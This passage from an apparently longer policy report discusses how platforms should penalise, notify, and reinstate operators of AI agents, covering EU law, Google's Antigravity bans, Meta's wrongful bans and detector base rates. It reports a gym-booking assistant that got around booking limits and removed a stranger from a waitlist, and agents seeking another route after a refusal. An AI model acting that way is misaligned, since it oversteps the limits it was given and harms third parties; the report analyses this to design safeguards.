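Careless configuration is a better explanation. The assistant could make live changes without asking, and Andrew already knew it had bypassed one limit when he asked about the waitlist. A fault in the model probably contributed, since the assistant tested a suspected flaw on a real person's place. Steinberger told ACS that the latest models from leading developers usually refuse to do such things. The company could check this by testing several of those models.

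The table shows what the company could do on these findings, and how its response would change with the facts:

| Party | If Andrew's account is right | If he told the assistant to use any means | If 200 other accounts show the same fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced members | Regain their place, or get another class if theirs has taken place | The same | The same, starting with the next classes to begin |
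| Andrew as user | Returns to fourth place and loses the improper advance bookings | The same | The same |
| Andrew as operator | Receives a notice, and has to approve cancellations and waitlist changes | Receives a strike, and the assistant stays suspended until he changes its instructions | Receives a notice, with no strike if the model was the main cause |
| Developers | Receive the log and a request to investigate | The same | Receive a fault notice with a deadline |
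| Booking company | Adds the missing permission check | The same | Also blocks all automated cancellations until the check works |

Andrew should lose what he gained even if he did nothing wrong, because the place was never his. The advance bookings may matter more than the waitlist, since each could have kept another member out of a class. It is unclear whether he kept those bookings.

Reporting the flaw should spare him a strike if he also disclosed that the assistant had removed somebody. If he reported only the flaw, the company could have fixed its software without learning that a member needed to be reinstated. He would then deserve some credit, but less.

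"Use any means" would not be a clear order to remove a stranger, since people often say such things without meaning them literally. It would be a careless instruction if Andrew said it before the first booking. But if he said it after learning that the assistant had bypassed the booking limits, he had good reason to expect another violation, and the company could reasonably treat this as intent. Even then, suspending one assistant would be enough, because he had no fleet and the harm was one place on a waitlist. The company would need his messages or Anthropic's logs to establish what he said, and the April logs may have been gone by August.

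The 200 other accounts would be easy to overlook. Under the counting rule, cancelling a stranger's booking has a weight of 20, and a violation caused by the model counts only towards the cap of 60. If each account belongs to a different operator and has cancelled one booking, none comes near the cap, but the 201 cancellations have a total weight of 4,020. The company should therefore also add up violations for each agent product and model.

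The company should check two other explanations before it sends a fault notice. All 200 accounts might belong to one operator, perhaps a business that resells places in popular classes, in which case the company should suspend the fleet. Or users might have heard about the flaw and asked their agents to exploit it. A sudden rise just after the August news reports would suggest this, and the company would then have to judge users by the instructions they gave. Adding the missing permission check would stop all these agents whatever the explanation, so the company should do that before it decides who was at fault.

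### Signs that a ladder is failing

A ladder can fail because its lower rungs have no consequences. The clearest sign is an operator still on the first rung after three notices about the same fault. Meta restricted one Facebook user ten times without limiting the posts in which he was breaking the rules. A platform can measure the problem by counting how many of its deadlines pass without a fix or further action.

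The opposite failure is going straight to a ban. In February 2026, Google cut off people who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, its AI coding platform. VentureBeat reports that Varun Mohan, a Google DeepMind engineer, blamed "malicious usage" for overloading the service but admitted that some of them didn't know they were breaking a rule. In a Google forum thread, *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, one user described losing access to every project in an account, including the backups, after testing OpenClaw in one project. Google told VentureBeat that it had cut off access only to Antigravity.

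On 27 February, Google announced it was readmitting everyone it had restricted. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google also listed the forbidden tools by name and promised clear steps for restoring accounts in future. An overloaded service can justify a hold or a rate limit within minutes, but users needed the list of forbidden tools before they lost access. A platform should suspect that it is jumping to bans if many of the operators it bans never received a notice, or if it later reverses a large share of its bans.

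Displacement to new accounts is harder to see, because each ban looks like a success. Suppose a platform bans operators responsible for 1,000 violations a month, but the monthly total falls by only 200. The more likely explanation is that many of the banned operators have returned, though other operators may have become worse. A rise in registrations soon after a wave of bans would support this, especially if the new accounts do the same work at the same hours as the banned ones. The platform should then make new identities more expensive instead of banning faster.

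Operators may also start to hide incidents. A platform can check for this by recording whether it first hears about each incident from the operator or from a victim. If operators report fewer incidents after the platform introduces a harsher penalty, but victims complain as often as before, the penalty has probably discouraged reporting without making agents safer.

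## Notice, appeal and return

A platform can prevent some of these failures by telling operators why it acted and by correcting its own mistakes quickly. An operator that doesn't know what its agent did wrong can't fix it, and one whose agent did nothing wrong needs a way to show that.

### What a notice has to contain

Suppose a travel company's booking agent cancels a stranger's hotel reservation. The platform could send the company this notice:

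| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Cancel only bookings made through your own account |
| Log extract | Request 48213 cancelled another customer's booking |
| Time | 3 December, 14:06:22 UTC |
| Affected agents | Agent B, while your other four agents show no similar requests |
| Measure in force | B cannot cancel bookings but can do everything else |
| Required fix | B must confirm who owns a booking before cancelling it, and pass a test |
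| Deadline | 10 December, after which the platform will suspend B |
| Records to keep | B's instructions, memory and tool logs since 1 December |
| Appeal | A link, and a person to contact |

The request number and exact time let the company find the same event in its own log. If its log contains no such request, somebody may have stolen the agent's key, and the company can send the log as evidence. The company can use the list of affected agents to decide whether to look for a fault in one agent's settings or in something all five share.

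The platform should specify the result the company must achieve, because it hasn't seen the company's software and may be wrong about how to repair it. The extract should leave out the names of the stranger and anyone who complained. In the simulated town, offenders attacked agents that had reported them, and human operators may also retaliate.

### A status that agents can read

This notice goes to the company, and an agent that keeps no memory may never learn of it. B could try to cancel another booking the next morning, receive an unexplained refusal and look for another way, as the gym assistant did when it got around the booking limits. The platform should therefore return B's current status with every refusal, in a fixed, machine-readable format. The status would include the block on cancellations until a fix passes, an instruction not to retry or try another method, and a reference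 to the notice B's operator should read.

Operators have good reason to make their agents distrust outside instructions, since hijackers use them, but such agents may also ignore status messages from the platform. The platform can reduce this problem by using short published codes and signing each message so that the operator's software can verify who sent it. The block remains in place even if the agent ignores the message.

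A status can't replace notice to the operator, because a person has to change the agent. An email doesn't guarantee that a person has read it. Some operators let their agents answer their mail, and the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun usually told it to deal with comments by itself. Before a platform treats a deadline as missed, it should try a second channel, such as a phone call, or require a person to confirm receipt.

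Article 14 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish their terms in a machine-readable format, so an operator could load the rules into its agent's instructions. The Act doesn't require services to provide the status of an individual account in such a format.

### Notice and appeal rights in the European Union

The Act does give account holders rights to an explanation and a review. Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. When such a service removes content or suspends an account, it has to give a clear statement of reasons no later than the day the restriction begins. In the final text from the Council of the European Union, the statement has to cover:

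- what the restriction is and how long it lasts
- the facts behind it, and whether the service used automated tools
- the law or rule at issue, and why the content broke it
- how to challenge the decision

The service may not name a person who complained unless this is strictly necessary. It need not explain its decisions to anyone whose contact details it doesn't have, or to senders of "deceptive high-volume commercial content", a category that includes much spam.

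Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform for free. If the complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and software alone may not make them. The article doesn't require this for the original suspension.

A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21. A national authority certifies these bodies, which must be independent of both sides. They normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases, and charge users little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. The body can't force the platform to comply, but the user can go to court at any stage.

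Businesses that sell through a platform have further rights under the Platform-to-Business Regulation, or *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). A platform that restricts or suspends particular goods or services must give the seller reasons by the time the measure takes effect. Before ending its whole service to a seller, it must give reasons and at least 30 days' notice. The notice period doesn't apply if the law requires faster action or the seller has repeatedly broken the terms. A platform that reverses its decision must promptly reinstate the seller and restore access to data.

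These rights belong to the person or company that holds the account, so a suspended agent has none of its own. Which rights its operator or user has depends on the platform and on what the agent did:

| Suspended agent | Who can complain | Digital Services Act | Platform-to-Business Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's agent that posts misleading listings on a large marketplace | The shop | Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Applies |
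| A hobbyist's agent that insults people on a large social network | The hobbyist | Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Does not apply |
| The same agent on a small company's forum | The hobbyist | Article 17 only | Does not apply |
| A customer's agent that evades a shop's purchase limit | The customer | Doubtful | Does not apply |

The Act exempts platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a modest turnover from Articles 20 and 21, so the small forum does not have to comply with them. It is less clear whether the Act covers the purchase limit. Articles 17 and 20 cover restrictions that a platform imposes because of information the user provided, such as a review or a listing. An excessive order or a cancelled booking fits that description poorly. Many violations peculiar to agents may therefore fall outside the Act, and platforms should voluntarily offer the same explanation and appeal for them.

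The Platform-to-Business Regulation is likely to shrink. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it in a package called the Digital Omnibus, but keeping its articles on suspensions and internal complaints until the end of 2032. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) proposes a compromise that would keep more of the regulation but end those two articles on the same date. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the member states agreed their position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own. The regulation was therefore still in force in late October, and neither version would remove the 30 days' notice requirement before 2033.

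National regulators have also begun to enforce the P2B Regulation after years of almost no action. According to BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth*, an Italian regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms in November 2025, and Booking amended its own in January 2026 to meet a French regulator's deadline.

The platform can stop a dangerous agent before the thirty days' notice is up. It can restrict the affected listings immediately, giving its reasons, and close the whole account only after the notice period ends.

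### Google's Antigravity suspensions

Google gave little information to the people it cut off who had connected OpenClaw to its Antigravity coding platform. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that complaints began around 12 to 14 February 2026, and that subscribers who paid $250 a month had no warning email, no grace period and no obvious way to appeal. Their software returned error 403, the standard web code for a forbidden request, with a message that Google had disabled the service because of a violation of its terms. The message gave an email address but did not identify the violation.

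Aminreza_Khoshbahar, in the Google forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, guessed that OpenClaw was the cause and would have expected Google to block the connection instead of the account. Another person in the thread wrote that Google's cloud support and its subscription support had each sent them to the other. A third quoted a reply that took three weeks to arrive. It finally identified the violation as using Antigravity's servers to power another product, but said a "zero tolerance policy" prevented Google from lifting the suspension.

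Google lifted suspensions for other users. In *Gemini Disabled on Antigravity IDE, How to Restore Access?*, a staff member announced "a system-wide automated unban for all affected accounts", and at least one user confirmed that it worked. Others in the thread reported new suspensions. Google also introduced an appeal form, but a user complains in *False Positive ToS Restriction Appeal* that it offered a checkbox and no space to explain. In *Appeal*, a user reports receiving neither the form nor an email.

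People whose appeals went smoothly had little reason to post, so these accounts can't show how common the problems were. But they consistently describe a lack of warning, and Google's decision to readmit everyone suggests it found its own response too harsh. Google reinstated users quickly and generously, but it didn't tell each of them what they had done. That matters because the subscriber who guessed the wrong cause lost access a second time.

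Analytics Insight's *Google Takes Action Against Antigravity Users Amid OpenClaw Concerns* quotes a user who wanted Google's service to return an error stating that it did not permit this use, as the user said Anthropic does. If Google could recognise OpenClaw's requests well enough to suspend accounts over them, it could probably have taken this milder step instead. Refusing the requests with an error would have reduced the load just as fast and explained the rule to users.

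### Meta's mistaken bans

Meta's users could appeal formally, but this did not always help them. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) draws on a New York Times investigation published in July. In March, Camille Hanson learned that Meta had marked her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion for alleged fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused, telling her that it would permanently delete all her information and adding, "You cannot request another review of this decision."

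Hanson lives in Portugal, where the Digital Services Act applies. She could still take the case to an out-of-court dispute body or a court, whatever Meta's own procedure allowed, and Article 20 required Meta to tell her so. Constantin describes the appeal as automated, which would have broken the same article if no qualified person supervised it. Deleting her data a week after the ban would have defeated the purpose of a six-month period for complaints. A platform should keep a suspended operator's data until every route of appeal has closed.

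Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got nothing back until the Times stepped in. Joe Thomas, whose pages Meta disabled after mistaking its own Muse agent for a hacker, needed help from a senator's office. An appeals process that works mainly for people with such contacts will fail most small operators.

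Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that its older tools had banned all five accounts the Times raised. Both points may be true, and they are a fair response to the claim that AI moderates worse than people, but they don't address the complaint about appeals. If human staff would make 1,000 mistakes, the new tools would still make 870, and each affected user would need somebody to notice the mistake. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review.

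One influencer regained an account, lost it within days over copyright, and then regained it again. When an appeal succeeds, the platform should fix whatever caused the mistake and mark the case so that the same evidence can't trigger another ban.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a very accurate detector can accuse more innocent agents than guilty ones. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 agents on a platform break a rule. The platform's software flags 95% of them, and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

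correct flags = 0.95 × 1,000 = 950

false flags = 0.02 × 99,000 = 1,980

Of the 2,930 flags, 68% are wrong. Innocent agents outnumber violators by 99 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high detection rate among the violators. The share depends heavily on how common violations are:

| Violators among 100,000 agents | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
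|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,800 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 1,980 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 95% |

A detector that worked well during a wave of spam can therefore become unreliable once the platform has removed most of the spammers, even though nobody has changed the detector.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If such a reviewer has the same error rates and examines all 2,930 flags, about 903 violators and 40 innocent agents remain flagged, so only 4% of those flags are wrong. Another AI model trained on similar examples may repeat the first one's mistakes and remove far fewer false flags.

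The platform has to decide what it can do before that second check:

| Measure | Can it rest on a flag alone? | What the platform needs to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Question to the operator, with no strike | Yes | Nothing |
| Emergency hold | Yes, for up to 24 hours | A violation confirmed in the log |
| Rate limit, loss of a permission or human approval | Only as part of a hold | A person's review of the log |
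| Suspension of the agent | No | A serious violation, or proof that narrower limits failed |
| Suspension of the fleet | No | Evidence about the operator as well as the agent |
| Termination | No | The same, and the operator's answer |
| Referral to authorities | No, except where the law requires an immediate report | A person's judgement that the suspicion is reasonable |

A flag in the example has a 32% chance of being right. By the earlier formula, a hold is worthwhile only if the harm it would prevent when the flag is right is more than about 2.1 times (0.68/0.32) the harm it would do to a harmless operator. Freezing cancellations will often meet this condition, but freezing a whole business over a suspected duplicate post will not.

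Appeals can't make up for suspending agents on weak evidence. Suppose the platform suspends all 2,930 agents, each with a different operator, and a third of the operators appeal. Reviewers reinstate 80% of the innocent agents whose cases they hear, and no violators. They reverse 528 of the 977 suspensions appealed, or 54%, but 1,452 innocent agents remain suspended, mostly because their operators never appealed.

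The Digital Services Act requires all but small platforms to publish how many complaints they receive, how long they take to decide them and how many decisions they reverse. These figures are useful, but a reversal rate is easy to misread. If the reviewers in the example recognised only one innocent operator in ten, the rate would fall to about 7% because they were missing more wrongful penalties. Apple's 4.9% reversal rate for terminated accounts is hard to interpret for the same reason. A platform can check its reviewers by having people who did not make the original decisions re-examine a random sample of cases, including some that nobody appealed.

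Some reviewers should come from outside the platform. A dishonest host in the simulated town upheld all of its own false accusations, and a platform that competes with an agent's developer also has a motive to be unfair. Outside review of every rate limit would be slow and expensive, but an operator facing termination should be able to request it.

### Explaining a decision without teaching evasion

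A detailed explanation can also help a dishonest operator. If a notice reveals that the platform linked two accounts because they were active within 12 seconds of each other, the operator can add a delay next time. Platforms often give this as their reason for saying little, and it is a good reason not to disclose detection methods.

The risk that spammers will adapt to a rule is a weak reason to hide it. If a platform allows 60 messages an hour and a spammer learns to send exactly 60, the spammer is obeying the limit. If 60 messages from that account are still too many, the platform should lower the limit, because a secret limit will also catch honest operators who had no way to know it.

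Secrecy also mainly harms operators who are innocent or careless. In the base-rate example, vague notices would keep 950 violators uninformed but also leave 1,980 innocent operators guessing. Many of the violators would be careless operators who would have fixed the fault if they had understood it. In research on content moderation, too, removals seem to work better when platforms explain them.

A platform can usually give the rule, the log extract and the required fix while withholding the signals and thresholds its software used. European law leaves room for this. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires reasons that are as precise "as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The platform must disclose that it used automated tools, but the article does not expressly require it to publish their settings. The Platform-to-Business Regulation lets a platform withhold reasons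 from a seller it terminates for repeated violations.

Sometimes a platform's only evidence is a signal it keeps secret, as when it bans an operator it believes owns an account it banned earlier. The platform should at least name the earlier account, so the operator can show who owns it, and let an independent reviewer see the rest of the evidence. If the platform won't show the evidence to anyone, it should impose no more than a temporary limit.

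### Conditions for return

An operator that wins its appeal should get back everything it lost, including its data, deposit and clean record. It should not face probation, because there was nothing to fix. An operator whose agent did break a rule should meet three conditions.

The fix has to pass a test that recreates the original situation. For the travel company, that means giving B access to other customers' bookings and checking that it leaves them alone. The platform can run the test on dummy bookings, so a failure harms nobody.

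B should then return with fewer permissions or a lower volume of actions, because a test can miss a fault that appears only in real use. Suppose B still breaks the rule once in 1,000 actions after the fix. At its normal volume of 50,000 actions a day, it would commit about 50 violations on the first day. At 500 actions a day, it would commit one every two days on average, and there would be a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation within six days. The platform should set the length of this probation in advance and lift the limits automatically if B commits no further violations, since an operator can't plan around a restriction with no known end.

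Strikes also have to expire, once both 90 days and enough clean actions have passed. If they counted forever, a busy operator would eventually reach the highest penalty through unrelated mistakes, even if it had fixed each one properly.

Return is more difficult after termination, because the platform has concluded that it can't trust the operator. YouTube used to treat termination as permanent, but in October 2025 it began letting some creators apply for a new channel a year after losing the old one. They start without their former subscribers, and YouTube excludes people it removed for copyright infringement.

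Platforms should terminate operators mainly for what the operators themselves did, and people may change their minds during a year's wait, even though the wait does nothing to improve an agent.

A platform could let a terminated operator reapply after a year if the operator has compensated its victims, pays a larger deposit and accepts a long probation for every agent. The platform should refuse operators who committed the most serious violations. Those who can reapply would have less reason to return under a false name, especially if the platform restarted the year each time it caught them doing so.
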